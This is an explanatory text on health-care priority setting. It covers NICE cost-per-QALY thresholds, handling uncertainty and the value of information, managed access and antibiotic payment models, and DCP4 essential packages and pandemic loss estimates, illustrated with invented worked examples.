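NICE expects the higher range to let it approve three to five more medicines or new uses of medicines a year, which will benefit the patients who need them. The change also lets companies charge more for drugs that would have passed anyway. At a limit of £35,000, the company selling the lung drug could charge £26,250 more than current care costs. It no longer needs to cut its price by £1,500 and could raise it by £2,250, with no extra benefit to patients.

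Sally Gainsbury of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, made this objection in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025). She expected the higher threshold to make health care more expensive without improving the population's health. The ABPI, the drug industry's trade association, had previously asked for the threshold to double and welcomed the increase. It said some companies could not offer their products at NHS prices, and had reported threats to withdraw investment from Britain.

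OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold* welcomes a formal way to change a threshold that had stayed the same for two decades, but asks whether any evidence supported the new one. Inflation alone does not justify an increase if the threshold is meant to reflect opportunity cost. Claxton and colleagues estimated that the cost of a QALY fell by 5% between 2007 and 2008, even before adjusting for inflation, while NHS spending rose by 6%. They warn against reading much into one year's change, but it illustrates how the appropriate threshold can fall as a health service becomes more productive.

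Cooban reports that a *British Medical Journal* analysis in July 2026 estimated that the deal would cost the NHS £45 billion by the end of 2036 and cause 229,000 extra deaths in England unless the government added money. A government spokesperson told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that the deal would not take essential funding from frontline services. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* objects that the analysis gives no value to the health that the extra medicines would provide.

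That is a serious omission, but it probably does not reverse the conclusion. If all £45 billion bought health at £25,000 per QALY, patients would gain 1.8 million QALYs. At the department's figure of £15,000 per QALY, existing services would have produced 3 million with the same money. Any of the money that only raises the price of drugs the NHS already buys would make the balance worse. New money from the Treasury would protect existing services, but the government could still have spent it on other care. Edwards (2026), in *Why raising NHS spending on new drugs by 25% is the wrong*, cites York research suggesting that £3 billion spent on prevention could produce 618,000 QALYs, or about £4,900 each.

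NICE also plans to adopt a new value set for the EQ-5D, which will change how QALYs are calculated. BMJ Group expects this to give more weight to the benefits of new medicines. If the lung drug's measured gain rose from 0.75 to 0.8 QALYs, its ratio would fall from £32,000 to £30,000, even though its price and its effect on patients had not changed.

### Paying more for severe and rare diseases

NICE can accept a higher price per QALY for treatments of the most severe diseases, using a severity modifier based on how much health patients lose to their illness, both in total and as a share of what they could otherwise expect. It can also accept a higher price where a disease involves large health inequalities, as with a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease. For some cures, NICE values future costs and benefits differently, which raises the price it will accept by about 10% on average.

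A severity adjustment can change a verdict. If NICE gave each QALY from the lung drug a hypothetical weight of 1.5, the gain would be 1.125 QALYs and the ratio would fall to about £21,300. But some of the patients who lose care to fund the drug may be just as ill. Claxton and colleagues argue that any extra weight for those who gain must also apply to those who lose. If both groups are equally ill, the weights cancel and the drug is no better value than before.

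For very rare diseases, NICE runs a separate programme with a threshold of £100,000 per QALY, rising to £300,000 for treatments with very large benefits. The 2026 increase left these limits unchanged. *Does NICE apply the rule of rescue in its approach to highly* calculates that each QALY gained at these prices displaces 6 to 60 elsewhere, if existing care costs £5,000 to £15,000 per QALY. NICE justifies the higher limit on the grounds that medicines for very few patients are difficult to develop and test. That explains why the medicines are expensive, but not why a patient with a rare disease should have a stronger claim than someone equally ill with a common one. Several respondents to the government's consultation complained of a "cliff edge" between the two programmes, because a disease slightly too common for the higher limit falls under the ordinary one.

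The rule of rescue, the urge to save identifiable people in danger even when the money would do more good elsewhere, may explain part of the willingness to pay so much. A child with a rare disease has a name and a family who can speak to the committee, while nobody can identify the heart patients who would lose care. NICE also has other aims. *An empirical ethics study of the coherence of NICE technology appraisal policy* finds that NICE's policy combines a concern for total health with priority for people who are worse off and a commitment to equality. Someone who accepts those aims can reasonably give up some total health for them, but needs to know how much they are giving up.

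### Germany's system without a threshold

Germany has no explicit limit on the price of a QALY. A joint committee of doctors, hospitals and insurers judges how much a new drug adds to existing treatment, and the insurers then negotiate a price with the company. A drug that adds nothing usually gets no higher price than the treatment it would replace. This avoids the public refusals that make NICE unpopular but still pushes companies to prove that their drugs work better. However, the committee compares a drug only with other treatments for the same disease, so it never has to consider whether the money would do more for patients with other diseases.

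## Deciding when the evidence on a treatment is uncertain

The lung drug in the previous section cost £32,000 per QALY, but every input to that figure was an estimate. The trial might have overstated the drug's effect, or patients might live longer than the model projects and need more years of treatment. When a committee has to decide now, it needs to know how likely it is to be wrong and whether better evidence would be worth the wait.

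### Running the model thousands of times

Analysts can test one input at a time by setting it to its best and worst plausible values. This shows which inputs matter most, but not what happens when several are wrong at once. A probabilistic sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together. Claxton, Sculpher and colleagues (2005) wrote *Probabilistic sensitivity analysis for NICE technology assessment* shortly after NICE began to require such an analysis with every cost-effectiveness model.

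The analyst first replaces each input's single value with a probability distribution, which gives the input's possible values and how likely each is. The distribution's shape depends on the input. *Cost-effectiveness of malaria diagnosis using rapid diagnostic tests*, a study in Afghanistan, used distributions confined to values between 0 and 1 for probabilities, and skewed ones for household costs. As in the Global Burden of Disease study, a computer then runs the model many times with randomly drawn inputs (1,000 times in the Afghan study). It records the extra cost and QALYs from each run.

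Here are five invented runs for the lung drug. Net benefit is the extra QALYs multiplied by the threshold, minus the extra cost, so the drug is worth its price when net benefit is positive.

| Run | Extra QALYs | Extra cost | Net benefit at £25,000 per QALY | Net benefit at £35,000 per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | £24,000 | −£5,250 | £2,250 |
| 2 | 1.10 | £26,000 | £1,500 | £12,500 |
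| 3 | 0.40 | £22,000 | −£12,000 | −£8,000 |
| 4 | 0.90 | £23,000 | −£500 | £8,500 |
| 5 | 0.60 | £25,000 | −£10,000 | −£4,000 |
| Average | 0.75 | £24,000 | −£5,250 | £2,250 |

The drug is worth its price in 0% of runs at a threshold of £20,000, 20% at £25,000, 60% at £35,000, 80% at £50,000 and 100% at £60,000. A graph of these shares against the threshold is called a cost-effectiveness acceptability curve. NICE asks for the probability that a treatment is cost-effective at £25,000 and at £35,000.

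The simulation can also change the central estimate. Suppose a patient's yearly risk of death is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. Life expectancy is about 1 / 0.1 = 10 years at the lower risk and 3.3 years at the higher one, which averages 6.7 years. Running the model once with the best guess for each input, here the average risk of 20%, would give about 5 years, so NICE normally wants its committees to use the average from the simulation.

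An acceptability curve can mislead because it shows how likely a treatment is to be worth its price, but not by how much. A treatment with a 60% chance of gaining 100 QALYs and a 40% chance of losing 500 will probably be worth its price, but on average it loses 140 QALYs. A treatment with a 10% chance of gaining 5,000 QALYs and a 90% chance of losing 100 gains 410 on average, even though it will probably turn out to be a mistake. A health service that makes hundreds of such decisions will usually produce more health by following the average than by following the more likely outcome.

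### Uncertainty about the model itself

All the runs use the same model, which may be wrong. *Taxonomy of types of uncertainty in cost-effectiveness models* separates uncertainty about inputs, which analysts handle by simulation, from uncertainty about the model's structure, which they usually handle by changing an assumption and rerunning the analysis.

Suppose the lung drug's trial lasted two years, and the estimate of 0.75 QALYs assumes that the drug keeps working afterwards. If the effect stops when the trial ends, the gain might be only 0.4 QALYs and the ratio £60,000. The results of thousands of runs that assume a lasting effect could still cluster tightly around £32,000. The York estimate of what the NHS gives up had a similar weakness.

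NICE therefore asks for separate scenarios in which, for example, the effect stops, fades or continues after the trial. Analysts can also give each scenario a probability. If the lung drug's effect has a 70% chance of lasting and a 30% chance of stopping early, the average gain is 0.645 QALYs and the cost per QALY gained is about £37,200, which is above NICE's usual range. This gives the committee one figure that includes the structural uncertainty, but the 70% may be little more than an expert's guess.

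Another approach is to calculate the smallest gain that would make a treatment worth its cost, which NICE calls the switching value. At a limit of £35,000 per QALY, the lung drug is worth £24,000 if it gains at least 24,000 / 35,000 = 0.69 QALYs. The committee can discuss whether a gain below 0.69 is plausible without agreeing on exactly how likely it is.

Companies do not always explore these doubts properly. *EMA and NICE Appraisal Processes for Cancer Drugs* counts 14 submissions in the year to March 2018 whose only evidence of effectiveness came from studies with no comparison group. The companies had to make many assumptions in their models, and they often left the resulting uncertainty out of both the simulation and the scenarios.

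### What better evidence is worth

Suppose a treatment has a 60% chance of gaining 500 QALYs for the country and a 40% chance of losing 500, after counting the care it displaces. Adopting it gains (0.6 × 500) − (0.4 × 500) = 100 QALYs on average. Refusing it gains nothing, so if the committee has to decide now, it should adopt the treatment.

If the committee could learn the truth first, it would adopt the treatment in the good case and refuse it in the bad one. The average gain would then be (0.6 × 500) + (0.4 × 0) = 300 QALYs. Knowing the truth is therefore worth 300 − 100 = 200 QALYs, which is also the expected loss from adopting by mistake (0.4 × 500).

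Economists call this the expected value of perfect information. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines it as

EVPI = E[max NB] − max E[NB],

where NB is net benefit, E means the average over everything that might be true, and max means choosing the best option. In the first term the committee learns the truth and then chooses. In the second it has to choose on the average.

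The result sets an upper limit on research spending. If the NHS can produce a QALY for £15,000, 200 QALYs are worth £3 million, so no study of this treatment can be worth more than that. A real study would leave some doubt, so it would be worth less. Analysts can also estimate the value of a study of a given size, or of learning one input, such as how long the effect lasts.

Information has value only if it could change the decision. If the treatment would gain 500 QALYs in the good case and 100 in the bad one, the committee should adopt it either way. Learning which case is true would therefore have no value, even though the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

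The same calculation can be applied to the lung drug simulation. At £35,000 per QALY, full knowledge would let the committee avoid the losses in runs 3 and 5, which is worth (£8,000 + £4,000) / 5 = £2,400 per patient. *Cost-effectiveness of direct surgery versus preoperative octreotide therapy* multiplies such a figure by the number of patients who would face the decision while the treatments remain in use. With 10,000 patients, research would be worth at most £24 million. This helps explain why NICE wants stronger evidence for treatments that would use more of the NHS's resources. But the value of information won't reflect doubts about the model's structure if the simulation leaves them out.

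### Approving, refusing or waiting

NICE can recommend a treatment, perhaps only for some patients, or refuse it. It can also recommend a treatment only within research, in which case the NHS has no duty to fund it for everyone else. For medicines, it can also choose managed access, in which the NHS pays for the drug temporarily while someone collects more data. The drug must have a plausible chance of being cost-effective at the agreed price, and the missing evidence must be obtainable within five years. If NICE refuses the drug after that period, new patients can no longer get it.

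To choose between these options, a committee has to consider what it could undo later. Suppose the treatment with the 60% chance of success would gain or lose 50 QALYs a year for ten years, and a two-year trial would show which. If the committee adopts it now and drops it after a bad result, the average gain is (0.6 × 500) − (0.4 × 100) = 260 QALYs. If it waits for the trial, the average gain is 0.6 × 400 = 240 QALYs, so adopting now is slightly better.

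Now suppose that the NHS also has to spend £1.5 million on training and equipment that have no other use. At £15,000 per QALY, other patients lose 100 QALYs as a result. Adopting now gains 260 − 100 = 160 QALYs on average. Waiting gains an average of 0.6 × (400 − 100) = 180, because the NHS spends the money only if the treatment works. The irrecoverable cost has changed the better choice from adopting now to waiting, although the evidence on the treatment is the same.

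Approval can also prevent the trial, because patients have little reason to join a study that might give them the old treatment if their doctor can prescribe the new one. If early adoption meant that nobody ever learned how well the new treatment works, it would gain only 100 QALYs even without the equipment cost, compared with 240 from waiting.

But waiting also causes losses that can't be recovered. If the treatment works, patients lose 100 QALYs during the two-year trial. Approval after two years won't help someone whose cancer kills them within a year.

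The problem is worse for one-off treatments, because the NHS may pay the whole price before anyone knows how long the benefit lasts. NICE's manual allows a lower discount rate for treatments that restore very ill people to near-full health for a long time, but the committee has to check that the model includes any irrecoverable costs or that a commercial agreement reduces them. Under such an agreement the NHS could, for instance, pay in instalments that stop if the benefit ends.

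### The Cancer Drugs Fund

England created the Cancer Drugs Fund in 2010 to give patients faster access to expensive cancer drugs, including some that NICE had refused or had not yet reviewed. According to *Scoping Review of International Experience of a Dedicated Fund*, it began with a budget of about $256 million a year. It spent $359 million in 2013 and $598 million in 2015/16. The fund let patients get drugs that did not meet NICE's cost-effectiveness threshold, but every overspend left less money for other uses.

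In July 2016 the government turned the Cancer Drugs Fund into a managed access fund with clear rules for when a drug enters and leaves. NICE now appraises all new cancer drugs. NICE staff and clinicians assess whether each drug is suitable for the fund, as Paul, Wakefield and colleagues (2025) describe in *OP62 Trends In Uncertainties And Outcomes*.

This works only if the data collected can answer the committee's questions. *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?* examined 29 NICE appraisals of cancer drugs from 2014 to 2016. Two common concerns were that trials followed patients too briefly to measure survival and provided too little evidence on how the drug compared with the alternatives. Two more years of follow-up can help with survival but much less with the comparison, because every patient in the fund receives the new drug, so the data don't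 show how similar patients would have done without it.

Funding decisions in those appraisals depended on the expected cost per QALY, not on uncertainty. This is a reasonable way to decide whether to adopt a drug, for the reasons given above, but it does not settle whether to collect more evidence. The reformed fund at least makes that decision separately.

*An evaluation of managed access agreements in England based on stakeholder experience* lists early access for patients and help for companies with data collection among the advantages of temporary funding. It also reports concerns about the administrative burden, the expense and the quality of the resulting evidence. In most countries with such schemes, the company pays for the data collection, according to *HTA decision-making for drugs for rare diseases*. That saves public money, but a company already selling its drug has little incentive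 to quickly produce results that might end those sales. A firm time limit therefore seems essential to me, as does a willingness to refuse further funding when it expires.

### Paying for antibiotics as insurance

All these calculations assume that a treatment's value comes from the patients who use it. A new antibiotic may be most valuable if doctors hardly use it, because bacteria then have less chance to become resistant before an emergency. But a company that is paid per dose cannot recover its costs from a drug that doctors hardly use. In 2020, 41 new antimicrobials were in clinical trials, compared with about 1,800 cancer immunotherapies.

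The UK tested a different payment method, in which the NHS pays a company a regular fee however much of its drug is used. To inform the fee, NICE had to estimate each drug's total benefit to the population instead of a cost per QALY. It did this for two drugs, in *Cefiderocol for treating severe drug-resistant gram-negative bacterial infections* (2022) and *Ceftazidime with avibactam for treating severe drug-resistant gram-negative bacterial infections*.

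The evidence was weak even for ordinary use. Few patients in the cefiderocol trials had the resistant infections that mattered most, so the academic team that built the model relied on laboratory tests of whether the drug stopped bacteria growing. Five to seven experts then estimated what those results meant for deaths and time in hospital among patients whose infections had already been tested.

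NICE also considered five wider benefits of antibiotics.

| Benefit | Meaning | Treatment in the cefiderocol appraisal |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | A drug that attacks few kinds of bacteria replaces one that attacks many, which slows resistance | None, because cefiderocol attacks many kinds |
| Transmission | Treated patients infect fewer other people | No estimate; unlikely to be a benefit |
| Enablement | Operations, transplants and cancer treatment can go ahead | Partial estimate, with the rest left to judgement |
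| Diversity | Doctors rely less on any one drug | Judgement only |
| Insurance | An effective drug is available if resistance defeats the others | A separate scenario, then judgement |

For the insurance scenario, the team imagined a new pathogen that only cefiderocol could treat. An infectious disease expert on the committee suggested a 1% chance that it would emerge after ten years, infecting 25 people in the first year and 20% more each year after that. If it did emerge, about 650 people would catch it in the remaining ten years of the model, so with a 1% chance the expected total is six or seven infections. The team estimated that 600 to 1,300 patients would be eligible for ordinary use every year, so a calculation based on averages makes the insurance look almost worthless.

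That result depends heavily on guesses. The number of infections would still be growing when the model stopped, and nobody had evidence for the 1%. The committee also thought the NHS should be risk-averse, meaning it should pay more than the expected benefit for protection against a disaster, as a household does when it insures against fire. But the committee had no basis for deciding how much more.

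The committee increased the model's estimates of each drug's benefit. For cefiderocol, the model's estimate was 5,400 QALYs over 20 years. The committee doubled this to 10,800 because it thought at least twice as many patients would benefit, then added 50% for everything else the model had missed, for a total of 16,200. For ceftazidime with avibactam, it doubled 3,700 to 7,400 and added 20%, for a total of 8,880. It assigned at least 60% of each total to a ten-year contract. At 60%, that is about 970 QALYs a year for cefiderocol and 530 for ceftazidime with avibactam.

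Two-thirds of the cefiderocol total therefore comes from the committee's adjustments. The 50% covers enablement, diversity, insurance and likely growth in resistance that the model left out, and NICE gives no separate figure for insurance. Its reasoning about insurance is almost identically worded for both drugs, so a reader cannot tell how much of the gap between 50% and 20% reflects a difference in insurance value.

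In *Exploring the views of infection consultants in England*, hospital consultants rated the insurance value of both drugs highly, at 4.46 out of 5 for cefiderocol and 4.35 for ceftazidime with avibactam. These scores cannot be converted into QALYs, so they cannot show whether 50% was too much or too little.

I think the committee was right to add some value for the protection, because counting it as zero would also have been a guess, and probably a worse one. It should have published a separate figure for insurance, even a rough one, so that others could challenge it. NICE has recommended research into ways to measure all five benefits.

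## Choosing a package of health services and costing pandemic risk

A health minister in a poor country may have to decide which services the public system should offer, from childhood vaccines to kidney dialysis. These services all compete for one budget, so judging each treatment separately against a threshold, as NICE does, is not enough. Many governments therefore draw up an essential package, a list of services they commit to providing to everyone who needs them.

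*Disease Control Priorities* (DCP), a series that the World Bank has published since 1993, collects evidence for choosing a package of health services. Its fourth edition also estimates the expected harm from pandemics, which barely appear in disease-burden figures until they happen.

### From global tables to national choices

Bertozzi, Fan and colleagues explain in their *Introduction* to the second volume of the fourth edition that earlier editions were mainly for universities, international organisations and large donors. A donor with no particular country in mind could use a worldwide table of cost per DALY averted to see which services usually produce the most health for the money.

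According to *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, by Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues, the third edition grouped services into 21 model packages and added 71 policies that involve other parts of government. Each package covered the concerns of one professional community. A package for surgery can help surgeons decide which operations to offer first, but a minister also has to decide whether the next million dollars should go to surgery or vaccines.

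The fourth edition (DCP4) starts from the decisions of individual countries. Its first volume, *Country-Led Priority-Setting for Health* (2025), has chapters on building packages that a country can deliver, on the role of private providers, and on checking whether patients receive the services. Its contributors include Amir Aman, a former health minister of Ethiopia. The second volume, on pandemics, appeared online in September 2025.

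### Building a package

Planners start by listing the services they might offer and defining each one. "Blood-pressure treatment" could mean drugs for everyone with a high reading or only for people at high risk of a stroke, and the two have very different costs. For each service, planners then estimate how many people need it, what it costs and how much it improves health.

Many of these estimates come from studies in other countries, so planners have to adjust them. Suppose a malaria programme costs $4 per person each year and halves the disease burden. Where malaria causes 0.08 DALYs per person each year, the programme averts 0.04, at $100 per DALY. If malaria were a tenth as common, the same $4 would avert only 0.004 DALYs, at $1,000 per DALY. Wages, drug prices and existing coverage also differ between countries, so an unadjusted figure from an international table can easily be several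 times too high or too low.

Here are adjusted figures for an invented country with $65 million a year to spend.

| Service | Yearly cost | DALYs averted | Cost per DALY averted | Households kept out of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood vaccines | $20 million | 400,000 | $50 | 500 |
| Tuberculosis treatment | $15 million | 150,000 | $100 | 3,000 |
| Blood-pressure drugs | $30 million | 100,000 | $300 | 1,000 |
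| Emergency surgery | $20 million | 50,000 | $400 | 10,000 |
| Kidney dialysis | $25 million | 2,500 | $10,000 | 4,000 |

If the planners fund the services in the table in order of cost per DALY, starting with the lowest, the first three use the whole budget and avert 650,000 DALYs. Surgery is fourth, so it gets no funding.

But the $300 for blood-pressure drugs is an average, and planners who see only one average figure per service can miss a better package. Suppose the first $10 million treats the patients at highest risk and averts 60,000 DALYs, so the other $20 million averts only 40,000, at $500 each. Surgery would avert 50,000 DALYs for that $20 million. The planners can then avert 660,000 DALYs with the same budget if they treat only the high-risk patients and add surgery. They also keep at least 13,500 households out of poverty instead of 4,500.

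The package also has to fit the available staff and buildings. A country with enough money for 50,000 operations may have enough surgeons for only 20,000. It should then spend the remaining money on something else until it has trained more surgeons.

A committee then discusses the draft with clinicians, patients and local officials, who may know that a clinic has no electricity or notice a figure that looks wrong. They may also argue for services that rank low in the table, such as dialysis, which the rule of rescue can favour because patients die without it. If the committee moves surgery's $20 million to dialysis, the money averts about 2,000 DALYs instead of 50,000.

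Providing all five services would cost $110 million. A government that promises them all on a budget of $65 million will still ration care, but through queues, drug shortages and unofficial fees rather than a deliberate decision about who goes without.

Finally, the planners have to revise the package as prices and evidence change. If the cost of treating the lower-risk blood-pressure patients fell by half, to $250 per DALY, treating them would produce more health than surgery for the same money.

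### Counting households kept out of poverty

The last column of the table comes from extended cost-effectiveness analysis, which the third edition introduced. An ordinary analysis adds up the health gained, and the extended version also estimates who gains it and how much public payment protects families from medical bills.

Suppose an operation in the surgery programme costs $400 and the poverty line is $1,000 a year per household. A family with $1,200 that pays for an operation has $800 left and falls below the line. If the government pays, the family stays above it. A family with $5,000 stays above the line either way.

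The programme pays for 50,000 operations. Suppose 20,000 of the patients would otherwise have gone without, and the operation averts 2.5 DALYs for each of them, which gives the 50,000 DALYs in the table. The other 30,000 families would have paid for the operation themselves, so the programme saves them money but doesn't improve their health. If 10,000 of these families have incomes between $1,000 and $1,400, the programme keeps those 10,000 out of poverty.

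The cost also depends on whose money the analyst counts. The ministry spends $20 million, or $400 per DALY averted, but $12 million of that replaces fees that families were already paying. The country as a whole therefore spends $8 million more, or $160 per DALY averted.

Counting households that cross a poverty line misses some of the worst hardship. A household with $900 is already below the line, so it does not count as newly poor when a $400 bill leaves it with $500. Analysts can reduce this problem by also reporting the fees avoided in each income group.

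Health and financial protection can also conflict. If the last $20 million spent on blood-pressure drugs averted 70,000 DALYs instead of 40,000, choosing surgery would give up 20,000 DALYs to keep roughly 10,000 more families out of poverty, or about two DALYs per family. The committee, not the analyst, has to decide whether to accept that trade-off.

### Errors at the top of a table

Some entries in a long table will be wrong. An analyst might count everyone infected with a parasite as ill, even though most have no symptoms, or treat a benefit that lasts a year as if it lasted for life. Either mistake could make a service look ten times more cost-effective than it is.

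Ranking makes such mistakes more harmful. If 20 services all actually cost $200 per DALY averted, but the estimates are wrong by up to a factor of ten in either direction, the top-ranked service might appear to cost $20 and the bottom one $2,000. A donor who funds the top few will choose the services whose costs the analysts underestimated most. The lowest cost estimates therefore need the most checking, and outsiders can check them only if the analysts publish their calculations.

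### Estimating the yearly toll of pandemics

To compare pandemics with diseases such as tuberculosis, planners need an expected loss, the sum of each possible toll multiplied by its probability.

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018), in *Pandemic risk*, made such an estimate for influenza, which also forms a chapter of DCP's third edition. They divided pandemics into two groups. The milder group has a 2% chance of occurring each year and kills an average of 2.5 people in every 10,000. The severe group has a 1.6% chance and kills 58 in every 10,000. The expected toll is therefore

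(0.02 × 2.5) + (0.016 × 58) = 0.98 deaths per 10,000 people a year,

or about 720,000 deaths in the world population of 2015. Severe pandemics account for about 95% of these deaths, although they are slightly less likely than milder ones. But the influenza pandemic of 1918 is the only one since 1700 in their list that was this severe, so they had to rely on a commercial model from the insurance industry for the severe group.

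In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, written for the fourth edition, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues simulated 100,000 versions of next year. Insurers use similar models for earthquakes and hurricanes.

Each outbreak in the simulation begins with one infected person. The model draws the disease's properties from ranges based on earlier outbreaks, which *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response Chapter 2 Annexes* lists. In the influenza runs, an infected person initially infects between one and three others on average, and between 0.017% and 29% of cases die, with low death rates much more common than high ones. The model then follows the disease day by day as people fall ill, recover or die, and as commuters and air passengers carry it elsewhere. Countries differ in how well they respond. An influenza vaccine arrives after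 180 days at the earliest, and in some runs never. The outbreak ends when nobody is infected.

The researchers then choose a death toll and count the simulated years in which an outbreak at least that deadly begins. An outbreak that kills 10 million or more people begins in about 4,200 of the 100,000 years, so the yearly chance is about 4.2%. Plotting this chance for every death toll gives an exceedance curve. If the risk stays the same and each year is independent, the chance of at least one outbreak that kills 10 million or more over ten years is 1 − (1 − 0.042)^10, or about 35%.

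| Deaths worldwide | Chance in one year | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 6.3% | 48% | 80% |
| At least 10 million | 4.2% | 35% | 66% |
| At least 25 million | 2.6% | 23% | 48% |
| At least 100 million | 0.6% | 5.8% | 14% |

Averaged over the simulated years, influenza kills about 1.6 million people a year and new coronaviruses about 0.9 million, for a total of 2.5 million. That is close to the 2.4 million who die each year from ordinary lower respiratory infections. But most simulated years have few or no pandemic deaths, while a few have tens of millions. Ebola and similar fevers add only about 26,000 deaths a year, nearly three-quarters of them in Africa.

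### How far to trust the estimate

The distribution has a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average. Only 1.4% of the simulated outbreaks kill more than 50 million people, but they cause 68% of the deaths. Outbreaks that kill more than 100 million cause about 45%. If outbreaks above 100 million deaths cannot happen, the expected number of deaths falls from 2.5 million to about 1.4 million a year.

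There is very little historical evidence about such events. Madhav and colleagues acknowledge that a society facing one might stop the spread through drastic measures or might collapse, and their model covers neither case. *When models and reality clash* (REPPARE, University of Leeds, 2024) questions whether the maximum tolls in predictions of pandemic deaths are realistic, and whether people would die at the ages predicted. These ages affect how many DALYs the deaths represent. In the DCP simulations, people aged 20 to 39 account for 710,000 of the 2.5 million expected deaths.

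Madhav and colleagues call their figure a lower bound because it leaves out laboratory accidents, deliberate attacks, unknown pathogens and several kinds of known disease. But their estimate for the diseases they do include could be too high, in which case the figure might not be a lower bound. The published confidence intervals for the curve cover only the chance variation between samples of simulated years. The researchers give no interval for the 2.5 million because they think a narrow one would suggest more precision than they have.

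Their comparison with COVID-19 also needs care. They put the yearly chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3%, or once in 33 to 50 years, and cite 6.5 million reported COVID-19 deaths. On their own curve, a 2–3% chance corresponds to roughly 20 to 35 million deaths. That fits estimates of about 27 million excess deaths, which include unrecorded COVID-19 deaths and deaths from disrupted health care. But the curve is meant to count only deaths caused directly by infection. The researchers suggest there were 11 to 12 million of those in 2020 and 2021, and on the curve a pandemic of that size has a yearly chance of about 4%, or once in 25 years.

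The model code is commercial property, so outsiders cannot easily find out how much the total depends on any one assumption, and a small error in the code could go unnoticed for years. Fan and colleagues' simpler calculation is easier to check. Their printed formula for the chance of either kind of pandemic has 0.2 where it should have 0.02, but readers can tell from the other figures that this is a misprint and that the stated answer of 3.6% is correct.

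### Turning deaths into money

To compare pandemic preparation with spending outside health, economists convert these losses into money. Ferranna, Bloom and colleagues, in *Pandemic Preparedness and Prevention*, use the formula

L = VSL × D + Y × Δ(D),

where D is the number of deaths, VSL the value of a statistical life, Y the world's GDP, and Δ(D) the share of GDP lost in a pandemic that kills D people. They set the worldwide value of a statistical life at $1.3 million, which they derive from a US value of $10 million by adjusting for lower incomes elsewhere.

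They apply the formula to a pandemic that kills 12.3 million people when a vaccine arrives after about a year. They value the deaths at about $16 trillion and the lost output at about $3 trillion, for a total loss of about $19.1 trillion. The exceedance curve gives a 4% yearly chance of a pandemic at least this deadly. The expected loss from all pandemics is therefore at least 0.04 × $19.1 trillion a year, or about $764 billion.

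*Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, by Glennerster, Che and colleagues in the same volume, gives a lower figure for pandemics of every kind and size. It puts expected losses at $712 billion a year, made up of $519 billion from deaths, $112 billion from lost output and $81 billion from lost schooling. Its estimate of how often pandemics occur is based on a different source, a record of nearly 500 epidemics since 1600.

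The table compares the losses from deaths alone. The figures marked with an asterisk are calculated here from the stated value of $1.3 million per death.

| Estimate | Diseases | Expected deaths a year | Expected loss from deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Influenza | 720,000 | $490 billion |
| Glennerster and colleagues | All | about 400,000* | $519 billion |
| Madhav and colleagues | Influenza and coronaviruses | 2.5 million | about $3.3 trillion* |

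The first two money figures agree mostly by coincidence, so one does little to confirm the other. Fan and colleagues expect nearly twice as many deaths but value each one at about half as much. Madhav and colleagues expect about six times as many deaths as Glennerster and colleagues, although their model covers fewer diseases. A finance ministry could reasonably use any of these estimates to show that pandemics deserve attention, but shouldn't treat any of them as precise.

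### What to buy with the money

In *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues recommend measures that would work against many diseases, since the next pandemic may not resemble COVID-19. They want governments to enforce laboratory safety standards, watch for new infections in people and animals, secure oxygen supplies, build regional vaccine factories and arrange emergency finance in advance. They based their priorities largely on expert opinion, because few economic evaluations of these measures exist.

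A large expected loss can partly make up for this gap. Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate that preventing diseases from passing from animals to people would cost $20 billion to $30 billion a year, and say nobody knows how well it would work. At $30 billion, prevention would repay its cost if it reduced expected losses by about 4% on the $712 billion estimate, or by about 1% on the $3.3 trillion one. Both reductions seem plausible, so the disagreement over the size of the risk may not matter much for this decision. But even if prevention repaid its cost, there could be better uses for the $30 billion.

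Faster vaccines look even more valuable in the simulations. In Ferranna and colleagues' example, having a vaccine ready for emergency use within 100 days of detection reduces deaths from 12.3 million to 387,000 and the loss from $19.1 trillion to $1.1 trillion. At a 4% yearly chance of such a pandemic, the $18 trillion reduction is worth about $720 billion a year. The calculation assumes that the vaccine is 80% effective and that large-scale vaccination begins within 140 days, but Bertozzi and colleagues advise governments not to count on having an effective vaccine early in a pandemic. If the investment had only a one in ten chance of achieving the 100-day target, it would be worth about $72 billion a year. The benefit would be spread across the world, so a single country that paid for the work would receive only part of it.

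Some pandemic preparations also save lives in ordinary years, which makes them easier to fit into a national package. Suppose the invented country could spend $10 million a year on hospital oxygen and avert 20,000 DALYs from everyday use, at $500 each. Surgery averts 25,000 for the same money, so oxygen would be the better choice only if it also averted more than 5,000 DALYs a year, on average, from pandemics. A committee may find it easier to judge whether it would than to agree on the probability of a pandemic that kills 100 million people.

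## Comparing unlike policies in money

A health ministry can compare hospital oxygen with surgery in DALYs, but a finance ministry must also compare both with railways and flood defences, which mostly produce other kinds of benefit. Benefit-cost analysis allows this comparison by converting as many effects as possible into money.

Two government manuals explain how officials should compare unlike policies in monetary terms. Britain's Green Book covers both public spending and regulation, and its latest edition is HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)*. American agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, according to Robinson's *Guidance Is Not Enough*. They follow Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

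### A safety rule, step by step

Suppose a labour ministry is considering a rule that makes factories fit guards to a type of cutting machine. The figures here are invented.

Officials start with the baseline, which is what will happen without the rule. The machines now kill 30 workers a year, but factories are already replacing the oldest ones, so deaths would average 20 a year over the next decade even without the rule. With guards on every machine, they would average 10, so the rule prevents 10 deaths a year. An analyst who used today's 30 deaths as the baseline would estimate 20 deaths prevented, twice the actual benefit.

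The next step is to list the options and drop any that cannot achieve the aim. HM Treasury wants the shortlist to include "business as usual" as a benchmark, a cheap version of the proposal, and both more and less ambitious versions. In this example, the ministry compares putting guards on all machines with putting them only on large machines, which would prevent 7 deaths a year.

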